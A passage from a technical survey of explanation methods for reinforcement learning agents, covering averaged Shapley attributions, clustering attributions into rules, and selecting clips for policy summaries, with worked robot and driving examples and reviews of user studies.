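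The scores also cancel only if the engineer explains the same action in every state. If the engineer instead explains whichever action the agent took, they may not cancel. The car turns right at the first sign and left at the second, and direction contributes +0.25 to the turn taken in both cases, so its mean is +0.25.

This average has a simple meaning. Let Vₐ(C) be the variance of v_s(C) for action a across the visited states, and let w(C) be the weight of group C in the Shapley formula. Some algebra gives

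mean score for the action taken = Σₐ Σ_C w(C) [ Vₐ(C ∪ {i}) − Vₐ(C) ]

Extra information can't reduce these variances, so the mean is never negative. It measures how much of the variation in the agent's action probabilities the feature accounts for. For the robot, the mean is 0.146 for the battery reading and 0.038 for the range reading. These figures are almost the same as the mean absolute values, so this measure gives rare events just as little weight as they do.

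### Other ways of filling in missing features

The main alternative fills in missing features independently of the known ones. The signed mean is zero here too, but for a different reason. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that this kind of Shapley value averages comparisons between the state s and individual baseline states b. Each comparison divides π(s, a) − π(b, a) among the features, so swapping s and b reverses the sign of every feature's share. If both states come from the visited-state distribution, each pair is equally likely in either order, and the shares cancel.

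If a car follows only the arrow, direction gets +0.5 for turning right at the first sign and −0.5 at the second, while distance gets zero at both. These scores now correctly show that the car ignores distance, but the signed mean is still zero for both features.

The cancellation can fail if the baselines come from a different distribution. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that each set of background data defines its own target Shapley values, so compressing the data into a few cluster centres changes the quantity the software estimates. A single baseline is the extreme case. If the engineer compares every state with the first sign, direction gets 0 at the first sign and −1 at the second, for a mean of −0.5. If she compares every state with the second sign, the mean is +0.5. The car's policy is the same in both cases, so the sign of the mean depends entirely on her choice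 of baseline.

Gradients don't use a baseline, so they don't have to cancel when averaged across states. Suppose a controller's command is a weighted sum of its sensor readings. A sensor's gradient is its weight in every state, so the signed mean of its gradients is also that weight. With independent filling, the sensor's Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the reading and its average, so the signed mean of its Shapley values is zero.

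### When a feature that matters scores zero

Absolute attributions can't cancel when averaged across states, so analysts often use their mean to decide which features to discard. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this use of the mean is unsafe when the method fills in features independently. For points on a ring, the paper constructs a function that clearly depends on a feature even though that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point.

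A smaller invented case has the same fault. A robot works in three aisles, with or without a load, and sometimes stops.

| Aisle | Load | Share of states | Probability of stopping | Score of aisle | Score of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty | 25% | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| B | Empty | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |
| B | Full | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |
| C | Full | 25% | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| A | Full | 0% | 1 | – | – |
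| C | Empty | 0% | 1 | – | – |

In the states that occur, the aisle alone determines how likely the robot is to stop, and the load makes no difference in aisle B. Yet the aisle's mean absolute attribution is 0 and the load's is 0.125, because the method also queries the policy on two feature combinations that never occur, where its outputs exactly offset the aisle's effect. Filling in features from matching visited states instead gives the aisle 0.125 and the load 0.

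To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing any attributions, so that every aisle can occur with every load. They prove that a feature's SHAP values are zero across all these combinations exactly when the function doesn't depend on the feature over those combinations. They also prove that when the analyst uses KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, a small average on shuffled data justifies dropping the feature, however inaccurate the individual values are. In the invented case, shuffling raises the aisle's score from 0 to about 0.19 and gives the load a score of about 0.13.

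The remedy makes low scores trustworthy, but high scores remain ambiguous. The load's score of 0.13 comes entirely from input combinations the robot never encounters. A score on shuffled data describes how the network responds to possible inputs, which may differ a lot from what matters when the policy is in use.

Filling from matching visited states avoids the false zero. If a feature's scores for an action are zero in every visited state, the variance formula implies that the other features determine that action's probability in those states. However, this method can give nonzero scores to a feature that the network ignores, such as the distance on the road sign.

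### Averaging effects on return

Outcome attributions can remain nonzero after signed averaging. In the road-sign example, direction and distance each have an outcome score of 0 at the first sign and +2.5 at the second, so each feature's mean is 1.25.

The earlier proof doesn't apply because v_s(C) is now the return from this particular state when the agent has limited information there, not an average of the returns from other states. The car loses an average of 5 points by guessing at the second sign and has no matching gain at the first.

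Beechey and colleagues leave open whether this mean is useful. One reason to doubt it is that each attribution is computed by hiding features in only one state. Suppose the warehouse robot passes two points from which it can detect a pallet, and normally stops at the first. If the engineer hides the range reading only at the first point, the robot detects the pallet at the second and stops there. The return barely changes, so the range reading gets a score near zero, even though the robot would hit the pallet if the reading were hidden at both points.

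### Removing a feature everywhere

The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues contains a measure that deals with this case. They call it global SVERL-P, where SVERL stands for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning and P for performance. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each group of features C, construct a restricted policy π_C. In state s, it chooses actions with the average probabilities that the original policy has in visited states that match s on C.
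2. Starting from s, let the agent follow π_C in every state, and take its expected return as v_s(C).
3. Compute each feature's Shapley value φᵢ from these returns.
4. Average the Shapley values over the states that the original policy visits: Φᵢ = E[ φᵢ(s) ].

An average of local behaviour scores measures how much a feature shifts the agent's choices. Global SVERL-P measures how much return the agent would lose if it had to act without the feature throughout, averaged over the other features it might also lack. A feature can shift many choices without affecting the return, as the first road sign does. As an example use, the paper describes someone who wants to know which parts of a self-driving car's observations matter most for its driving, so that they can improve those parts of the road system.

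They tested the measure on a small grid where each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10. The best policy goes east from one starting square and north from every other square. The global scores were 1.43 for the agent's column and 0.64 for its row. The column alone determines the right move in every square the agent visits. The row helps in the first starting square, but its global score is positive even though an agent that knows only its row is more likely to go east by mistake in the second.

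The restricted agent can also reach states that the original agent never visited. If no visited state matches the known features there, step 1 has nothing to average, and the engineer needs a further assumption about what the agent would do. The score also applies only to a policy trained with all its features available. An agent trained without a range sensor might have learned to drive slowly, and would then lose much less than the score indicates.

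### The cost of exact values and how to approximate them

Exact Shapley values need an average over the states for each of the 2ⁿ groups that n features can form. For a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 15 features and over 100,000 states, one explanation takes more than 3 billion terms. Beechey and Şimşek describe this size as the practical limit for exact behaviour and prediction scores, and they could not compute exact outcome scores for this version. Outcome scores are harder because each combination of a state and a group defines a different policy, whose return has to be estimated separately. Global SVERL-P needs only one policy per group, but 15 features still require running 32,768 policies.

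Their approximation method, FastSVERL, trains two neural networks. The first receives a state in which a special value replaces the hidden features, and learns to predict the probability of an action. It can't distinguish states that differ only in hidden features, so the best it can do is to predict their average, which is v_s(C). The second network outputs a score φ̂ᵢ(s) for every feature. Its training minimises

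[ v_s(C) − v_s(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ(s) ]², summed over the features i in C

over many states and randomly drawn groups, with the groups drawn according to their Shapley weights. A final correction divides any remaining difference equally among the features, so that the scores have the right total.

In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available, the mean squared error of the tested networks fell below 0.01. This bound allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which is large compared with the car's behaviour scores of only 0.25. In tests on grids of different sizes, the amount of training grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features.

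They then trained behaviour explanations for much larger versions of the game.

| Features | States, at least | Training updates, first network | Training updates, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The amount of training needed before learning levelled off stayed roughly constant while the number of states grew more than six-thousandfold. However, levelling off doesn't show that the scores were right. No exact values exist to check them against for games of this size, and the second network learns from the first one's estimates, including their errors.

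A variant removes the first network. For each training step, it draws a single visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's action probability in that state in place of v_s(C). Individual steps become noisier, but the errors average out. In the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values of v_s(C).

Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanations alongside an agent that was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error rose sharply when the policy changed quickly, but it stayed fairly low with ten.

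For large problems, the engineer can use the zero-average result as a partial check on the estimated scores. She averages the scores for one fixed action over new visited states. The true mean is zero for every feature, so a mean clearly different from zero indicates an error in the estimates. Passing the check doesn't show that the scores are right, because a network that gave every feature a score of zero would also pass.

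## Grouping similar attributions and building rules from the groups

Averaging attributions over all states mixes decisions that the agent makes for different reasons. To separate them, the engineer can use a clustering algorithm to group decisions with similar attributions, and then describe each group on its own. Some researchers also use the groups to build rules that choose actions in the agent's place.

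### How clustering works

The engineer first computes a vector of scores for each decision:

Φ(s) = (φ₁(s), φ₂(s), …, φₙ(s))

She has to choose whether the scores explain the probability of "go" in every state or the probability of whichever action the robot took. Clustering needs hundreds or thousands of these score vectors, so with many features she would approximate them, for example with Beechey and Şimşek's method.

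Next she chooses a distance between vectors. The most common algorithm, k-means, uses straight-line distance. It starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres as small as possible:

Σⱼ Σ ‖Φ − μⱼ‖², where the inner sum runs over the vectors in group j and μⱼ is their average

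Straight-line distance depends heavily on the size of the scores. Suppose three decisions have battery and range scores of (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). The second is much closer to the third (0.14) than to the first (0.41), although the battery matters most in the first two. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) addresses this by normalising the attributions and comparing them as weighted rankings of features. It groups them with k-medoids, in which the centre of each group is one of the original attributions, so an engineer can look up the decision behind it. The time for each pass grows with roughly the cube of the number of decisions. Normalising can also make a decision that hardly depends on any feature look the same as one that depends strongly on them.

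The number of clusters is usually a matter of trying several values and comparing their silhouette scores. For one decision, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the decisions in the nearest other group. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the decision fits its group well. A score near 0 means it lies on the border between two groups, and a negative score suggests it belongs in the other group.

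The warehouse robot example shows how a high silhouette can mislead. The robot's Shapley vectors for "go" take only three values, one for each kind of state, so k-means with three clusters separates the kinds perfectly and the average silhouette is 1. With two clusters, the best grouping merges the 20 close-obstacle states with the 900 routine ones, because adding so few states to the routine group barely increases the total distance. The average silhouette is still 0.97. But positive and negative scores have cancelled again, this time inside a cluster, leaving the range reading with a mean score of −0.001, so the engineer would conclude that obstacles make no difference to whether the robot goes. She can prevent this particular merger by clustering each action's decisions separately.

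She then averages the scores within each cluster. To name a cluster, she needs to look at the states as well as the scores. The centre of the low-battery cluster, (−0.909, +0.009), shows that the battery reading makes going much less likely, but not which readings do so. If the raw states show that the battery was always below 20% in that cluster, she can write the rule "When the battery is below 20%, the robot charges."

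Finally, she checks the rule on new runs. She applies it to the raw features, without computing any attributions, and counts how often the robot does what the rule predicts. She can also assign the new decisions to the old centres, cluster the same decisions again from scratch, and compare the two groupings. The adjusted Rand index measures their agreement, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Every new decision has a nearest centre, even if it shows a behaviour absent from the original runs, so she should look separately at decisions that are unusually far from all the centres.

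### A mobile-network agent

Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, applied this procedure at Ericsson Research in a simulated network with three phones and three base stations. Each phone ran a copy of the same policy, which received 13 readings, such as signal strengths, current connections and the number of phones at each station. The policy could only connect the phone to a station or disconnect it, and the reward measured the user's quality of service.

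The policy was a self-explaining neural network, which computes its own attributions as part of each decision. The score of action a is

f_a(x) = Σ θᵢᵃ(x) xᵢ + b_a

where xᵢ is reading i, θᵢᵃ(x) is a weight that the network computes afresh in each state, and b_a is a fixed bias for the action. The contribution of reading i to action a is then θᵢᵃ(x) xᵢ. During training, a penalty discourages the weights from changing sharply between similar states.

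A large contribution to one action doesn't settle anything if the reading contributes just as much to another. The researchers therefore defined a sway score, which compares a reading's contribution to the chosen action a* with its largest contribution to any other action:

sᵢ(x) = θᵢᵃ*(x) xᵢ − max θᵢᵃ(x) xᵢ, with the maximum taken over the actions a other than a*

The formula can choose a different rival action for each reading, so the sways don't add up to the margin by which the chosen action won. They can even all have the wrong sign, as in this invented case with no biases:

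| | Chosen action | Rival A | Rival B | Sway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Reading 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

The chosen action wins by one point, but both readings appear to count against it. Comparing every reading with the same rival would avoid this. Against rival A, for example, the scores are −1 and +2, which sum to the true margin of 1.

Nowosadko and colleagues ran the policy for 18,000 timesteps (15 episodes of 1,200 steps). They removed actions that had no effect because the phone was out of range, then ran k-means on the sway scores for each action separately, trying two to six clusters and keeping the number with the highest silhouette score. This procedure always produces at least two clusters, even for an action with only one pattern behind it.

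For the action that toggles the connection to the third station, the researchers found two clusters. In one, signal strength counted strongly in favour of the action, while the second station's signal and the number of phones at the third station counted against it. In the other, only the first station's signal and connection status had noticeable scores, which surprised the researchers. The silhouette was 0.433, and they concluded that the second pattern probably had a weak cluster structure. The pattern could also come from the action itself, which connects a disconnected phone but disconnects a connected one, so a strong signal can count for or against it. Splitting the decisions by whether the phone was already connected before clustering them would test this.

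The self-explaining network used for the clustering performed about as well as an ordinary network. Its mean return over the 15 episodes was 1.780, compared with 1.805 for a version of it without the biases, 1.803 for the ordinary network and 1.428 for the best rule of thumb in current use. The three networks are too close to rank, since each mean has a reported spread of at least 0.2.

In five models trained with different strengths of the penalty, stronger penalties led to clearer clusters but lower returns. Because the penalty changes the policy, an engineer can't use it to get clearer clusters when explaining an existing policy.

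### How much depends on the local method

To validate their global scores, Nowosadko and colleagues averaged the sways for each action and compared the resulting ranking of readings with those from three other attribution methods. The correlation was strong for DeepLift and InputXGradient but weak at best for GradSHAP.

The strong correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. InputXGradient multiplies each reading by the gradient of the action's score, and for this network the gradient is

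∂f_a/∂xᵢ = θᵢᵃ + Σⱼ xⱼ ∂θⱼᵃ/∂xᵢ

The training penalty keeps the second term small, so InputXGradient is close to θᵢᵃxᵢ, the contribution the researchers used to compute the sways. DeepLift compares a state with a baseline. When the baseline is zero and the network is nearly linear, it also gives roughly θᵢᵃxᵢ. Agreement among the three methods therefore mainly confirms that the penalty worked.

GradSHAP compares the state with baselines drawn from a set of states. For a nearly linear network, its score is therefore about the weight times the difference between the reading and its average, as with the Shapley value in a linear controller. If a station's load is always 0.9 and has a weight of 1, InputXGradient gives it 0.9 in every state, while GradSHAP gives it about 0. Both scores are correct, and this difference probably explains at least part of the weak correlation.

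An engineer who clusters GradSHAP vectors may therefore find different groups than she would with another method, even from the same decisions. If another reasonable method does change the groups, she has to state in her description which method she used. The correlations also don't test the clusters, because averaging the sways for each action merges the groups that clustering separated.

### Telling trading strategies apart

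It is hard to know whether clusters are right, because nobody has a list of an agent's true reasons. An earlier study had something close to one. Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023), in *K-SHAP*, wanted to sort anonymous stock-market orders by the strategy of the trader who placed them. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one model, here a random forest, to predict the action from the state of the market, using the orders of all traders.
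2. Compute SHAP values for the model's prediction on each order.
3. Run k-means on the SHAP vectors.

They tested it in a market simulator, where they knew which strategy had produced each order. The strategies included market making, which means offering to both buy and sell, and momentum trading, which means following price trends. The table gives the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the true strategies for tests in which the researchers gave each method the number of strategies.

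| Strategies in the market | K-means on state-action pairs | Best other competing method | K-means on SHAP vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Clustering the raw pairs was no better than chance, while clustering the SHAP vectors recovered part of the true grouping, with fairly good results for three strategies and poor results for six. In two further markets, which contained one short-sighted and one far-sighted trading agent, clustering the SHAP vectors gave scores of 0.00 and 0.02. Compressing the vectors to two dimensions before clustering raised these scores to 0.42 and 0.25 but lowered the three-strategy score from 0.50 to 0.23.

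Coletta and colleagues say one reason SHAP vectors are easier to cluster is that all SHAP values are in the units of the model's output. Raw features come in different units, such as prices and volumes, so a feature with large numbers can dominate the distance. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the common scale, which an engineer can get more easily by standardising the raw features. Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some competing methods learned their own representation of the data and still scored at most 0.11.

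The study also shows that clusters can be better separated, as measured by silhouette, and still be useless for predicting behaviour. On real orders for three NASDAQ stocks, where the true strategies are unknown, clusters of raw pairs had silhouettes of 0.21 to 0.24, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 for clusters of SHAP vectors. The researchers then trained a separate model on each cluster to predict the next action. The models for the raw clusters predicted no better than a single model trained on all orders, while those for the SHAP clusters reduced the error by 19% to 36%.

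The method fails if the states don't contain enough information. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. The researchers tried to separate a player who always cooperates from one who always betrays. The clusters were random when the state was empty, but they separated the players perfectly when it included the time step and the opponent's previous action. The SHAP values also explain a model that receives only the state. If two traders respond differently to the same state, the model may average their actions, and the resulting explanation would fit neither trader.

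An engineer with access to the robot's policy can compute the attributions directly, without the imitation model. She would be looking for different habits within one policy, which may be less distinct than the strategies of different traders.

### From clusters to rules

A cluster centre doesn't specify what the agent will do in a new state. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, proposed a way to turn Shapley vectors into a policy that people can read. Their method, later named SILVER, clusters the vectors by action, looks for the boundary between clusters, and fits a simple formula to it. They tested it in two classic control environments.

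Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, with 9 actions, and Road Runner, with 18. A neural network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers. The method then has five steps:

1. Compute a Shapley vector for each state sampled from 1,000 episodes.
2. Run k-means with as many clusters as there are actions.
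3. For each pair of clusters i and j, find the recorded vector Φ whose distances to the two centres are most nearly equal, by minimising | ‖Φ − μᵢ‖² − ‖Φ − μⱼ‖² |.
4. Look up the state that produced this vector, and ask the policy which action it takes there.
5. Train a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression on these states and actions.

With k actions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of clusters, so the surrogate learns from only 36 boundary points in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner.

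Step 4 is the main change from the original method, which inferred the action from the nearest clusters. Qian and colleagues point out that this breaks down with many actions, because a state can lie near several clusters at once. The problem can arise with just three actions. Applied to the warehouse robot's vectors, step 3 selects these states:

| Pair of clusters | State selected as their boundary | Robot's action there |
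|---|---|---|
| Routine and low battery | Close obstacle | stop |
| Routine and close obstacle | Low battery | charge |
| Low battery and close obstacle | Routine | go |

Each selected state belongs to neither of the clusters it is supposed to separate. If the engineer labelled the first state "go" or "charge", after its two clusters, she would train her surrogate on a mislabelled example. Querying the policy gives the correct label, "stop". Even with correct labels, the states are not boundary states in the ordinary sense, because none of them is a close decision between two actions. A vector can be equally distant from two centres and far from both. Real data contain many more distinct vectors, some of which may lie between the clusters, but with 16 features the equal-distance condition still leaves 15 directions in which the selected vector can be far from both centres.

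Step 2 also relies on the doubtful assumption that each action has one cluster. K-means doesn't use the actions, so its clusters need not match them. If a taxi drives south for two different reasons, that action may need two clusters. Two actions with similar attributions may also end up in the same cluster.

The decision trees nevertheless played well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree for one of the three agents slightly outscored the agent itself, and in Road Runner two of the three trees did. But one of those two Road Runner trees chose the same action as its agent in only 54.7% of states, so it describes the agent poorly even though it plays well. Conversely, a logistic regression matched a Ms. Pac-Man agent in 82.9% of states but scored badly.

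### Training on all visited states

The later ReShap paper by Qian and colleagues dropped the boundary points. It trains the surrogate on every state in 1,000 episodes, each paired with the policy's action. It still uses Shapley values to show which features matter, but not to select the training data. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's return. DQN, PPO and A2C are the algorithms used to train the agents, and Lunar Lander is a game about landing a spacecraft.

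| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

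The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because those agents always take the same action, which any surrogate can copy.

Linear regression did badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds it, which has the same fault as averaging action numbers. For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree matched the agent's action more often than the logistic regression did (78% of states against 73%) but earned less than a quarter of its return. The paper treats return as the primary measure and agreement as secondary, but agreement matters more to someone who wants a description of the agent.

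Participants in both papers' studies, 30 in the first and 50 in the second, also worked out the tree's action from the tree. This tests whether people can read the tree, not whether the tree matches the agent. The four questions listed for the second study appear to belong to the earlier tree, because they give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, whereas the new tree first splits on feature 13, at 0.81.

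### What attributions add to the raw data

The Atari results don't show whether selecting states by their attributions helps. Trees performed well in both papers, but the first doesn't report a comparison with a tree trained on all states, and the second doesn't report one with a tree trained on boundary points. The ReShap paper compares the two approaches on CartPole, a pole-balancing task with two actions, and finds that they perform about equally well. But their rules can give different accounts of how the agent balances the pole. In the SILVER rule listed for PPO, the pole's angle and its rate of turn have equal weights, while in the ReShap rule the angle's weight is 6.5 times as large.

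Theory also gives a reason to expect little benefit. When missing features are filled in from matching visited states, as both papers describe, v(C) is the average of the policy's outputs over those states. Every Shapley value can then be computed from a complete log of states and action probabilities, without querying the policy again, so the vectors add no information about the policy beyond what is in the log. Gradients do add information, as do Shapley values computed with independent filling, because both depend on how the policy responds to inputs outside the log.

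The attribution vectors change which decisions count as similar. Two low-battery states in different aisles are far apart in their raw features but close together in their attributions, because the battery determines the action in both. This helps in discovering and naming groups, and the trading study is the best evidence that it can work. The rule for each group still has to come from the raw features, which contain the thresholds.

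If the policy outputs probabilities, the engineer can select training states more directly by looking for close decisions, where the two most likely actions have almost equal probability. A fair test of SILVER's selection would train one tree on the 36 boundary points, another on 36 random visited states, and a third on 36 close decisions, all labeled by the same policy. If the first tree didn't match the policy more often than the other two on new runs, the Shapley values would not have improved the rules.

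## Selecting examples of behaviour to show people

Clusters and rules describe a policy in terms of its features. A strategy summary instead shows clips of the agent acting, so it can describe even agents that see only pixels and have no readable features. How the engineer chooses the clips strongly affects what viewers believe about the agent.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

HIGHLIGHTS, which selects clips by state importance (the gap between the best and the worst Q-value), runs while the agent acts in a simulator and keeps a list of at most k clips. At each step, it does the following:

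1. Compute the importance of the current state.
2. If the list has room, add the state. If the list is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, and drop that one.
3. Save the states before and after an added state as its clip, because a single frame of a moving car reveals little about how it drives.
4. After adding a state, skip a fixed number of steps so that clips don't overlap.

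Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games. Each clip ended 10 states after the important state, and the algorithm skipped 50 steps after adding each state. If a danger builds up gradually, the algorithm may add an early state that only just qualifies and then skip the critical moment 20 steps later, which also falls outside the clip.

The most important states in a task often look alike, so a summary can show nearly the same scene five times. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV changes the comparison in step 2. It finds the state in the list that most resembles the new one, for example by straight-line distance between their features, and replaces that state if the new one is more important. Less important states can then stay in the list, because only more important states that resemble them can replace them.

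Suppose the warehouse robot's 20 close-obstacle states come from at least five separate encounters. Suppose also that each state most resembles others of its own kind, that low-battery and close-obstacle states resemble routine ones more than each other, and that the list begins with five routine states. After a long enough simulation, the summaries centre on these states:

| Kind of state | Share of experience | Random clips, on average | HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
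|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 4.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Low battery | 8% | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Close obstacle | 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |

HIGHLIGHTS shows five stops and nothing else. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV shows all three kinds of state, but only because the distance measure separates them. If the measure gave most weight to the aisle, two obstacle encounters in different aisles would count as different scenes, and both could enter the list.

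In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for neural networks that play Pacman from the screen image. They recorded 10,000 steps of play, ranked the states by importance and worked down the ranking, leaving out any state too similar to one already in the summary. They set the similarity threshold at the third percentile of the distances between 1,000 random states. This version removes near-duplicates but doesn't reserve places for less important kinds of state. The robot's obstacle encounters could fill all five places again if they differed from each other by more than the threshold.

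### Which gap to measure

Huber and colleagues also had to change the importance formula. Pacman has at most four moves in the simpler version that Amir and Amir used, but nine actions in the Atari version, and some of them overlap. "Left" and "up-left", for instance, often have the same effect. Two of the three agents in the study clearly avoided certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action learns little about its return, so the Q-value can be arbitrarily low, and the original formula depends on the lowest Q-value. The researchers therefore compared the best action with the second best:

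I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

For the warehouse robot, this changes the importance of routine, low-battery and close-obstacle states from 2, 10 and 100 to 1, 5 and 10, which keeps their order the same. Suppose the robot can also reverse but has almost never done so, and its network estimates a return of −500 for reversing in one routine state. This state has an importance of 510 under the original formula, which puts it at the top of the summary, but its importance is still 1 under the new formula.

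The new formula fails when two actions are equally good. If the robot could avoid a collision by stopping or turning aside, and both actions had a Q-value of 10, the close-obstacle state would have an importance of zero, even though going forward would lose 100 points. Overlapping actions cause the same problem once an agent has learned their values properly. An engineer can compute both versions and look closely at any state that ranks high on one and low on the other.

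Both formulas also tend to select states where the network's estimates are wrong. The five largest gaps among 10,000 states will include some that really are large and some that the network has overestimated, and the clips of both look equally significant to a viewer.

### What viewers learn from the clips

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Pacman agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored about 2,300, 2,700 and 3,800 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first five clips of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when participants compared the strongest agent with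 the weakest, possibly because the strongest took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games.

Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people were better at telling the 400-game agent from the 2,000-game agent with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people can't tell what a short summary has left out.

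Huber and colleagues asked whether such clips also work for neural networks, and whether explaining each decision makes the clips more useful. They trained three Pacman agents: one on the ordinary game score, one on a reward only for eating power pills (which let Pacman eat the ghosts for a while), and one with an extra penalty for being caught. Their 134 participants saw five clips of each agent. The clips were either random or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and were shown with or without saliency maps, giving four conditions.

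In one of the two main tasks, participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones. In the other, they chose the better agent from each of three pairs.

| Task | Random clips | Important clips | Random clips with maps | Important clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming what the agent cares about (points) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
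| Picking the better agent (out of 3) | 1.63 | 2.1 | 1.95 | 2.13 |

Without maps, people did significantly better at both tasks with important clips than with random ones. Guessing would have given 1.5 correct choices out of 3 in the second task, so the random clips were barely more useful than no clips. With maps, important clips still helped more in the first task, but the difference in the second was not significant.

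The saliency maps did not significantly improve results in either task. With random clips, the score for naming important objects was half as high with maps as without. The study tested only whether maps helped, so it doesn't report whether this drop was significant. Two results weakly suggested a benefit. With random clips, participants chose correctly between agents 65% of the time with maps and 54% without (p = 0.06). With important clips, their written descriptions of the agents' strategies scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.09), mainly because participants noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pacman.

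Fewer than a third of participants' justifications mentioned the maps. Some people in the pilot studies mistook widely spread attention on the maps for a sign of a good agent, because the agent seemed to be considering more information. In fact, it hadn't yet learned what to look at. The maps also barely distinguished one action from another, so they couldn't show why the agent turned left instead of right.

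In this study, the choice of states mattered more than the explanations attached to them. Huber and colleagues point out that researchers who test local explanations also choose which states to show, often without discussing the choice. However, their evidence comes from one game and one kind of saliency map, and a different kind of explanation did much better.

### Showing which rewards the agent expects

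Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition. This method divides the reward into components, such as eating pills and dying, and trains the network to estimate a separate Q-value for each. The agent chooses its action by their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward components c

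The warehouse robot's Q-value of −90 for moving towards an obstacle might be the sum of +10 from deliveries and −100 from collisions. A bar chart of these two numbers would show that the expected penalty for collisions far outweighs the expected reward for deliveries.

Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, for example whether a driving agent gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. They could also answer that the agent was indifferent. One study used a motorway simulator (127 participants after screening) and the other used Pacman (159). Each again had four conditions, showing random or important states with or without the extra explanation. Participants who got bar charts saw still images instead of clips, because the charts change from one state to the next and take time to read.

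The bar charts significantly improved accuracy in both studies. Without charts, showing important states worked better than showing random ones in Pacman but not on the motorway. With charts, the choice of states made no significant overall difference.

The task favoured the charts, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to rank reward components, and the charts displayed the agent's expected reward from each one. In Pacman, the researchers had also used the agents' Q-values, along with their actions, to decide which answers were correct. The result shows that people can identify an agent's preferences from a chart of Q-values. The study didn't test whether the charts help people predict what the agent will do.

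Some priorities remained hard to identify. One Pacman agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. About 30% of participants who saw important states recognised this, with or without charts, compared with 20% of those who saw random states with charts and 12% of those who saw random states without them. Random guessing among the three answers would be correct a third of the time.

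Reward decomposition also has to be part of the agent's training. If a policy was trained without it, an engineer could still run the agent many times and average each kind of reward separately. Those averages would describe what the policy receives, but the agent wouldn't have used them to choose its actions.

### Choosing examples that make the agent predictable

Another approach starts from the viewer. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, looked for the examples from which a simulated viewer could best reconstruct the policy. If T is a set of k examples and M is a model of how the viewer generalises, the task is to choose T so as to maximise

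ρ( π̂(T, M), π* )

where π* is the agent's policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that the simulated viewer infers from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two are. The researchers compared two models of the viewer:

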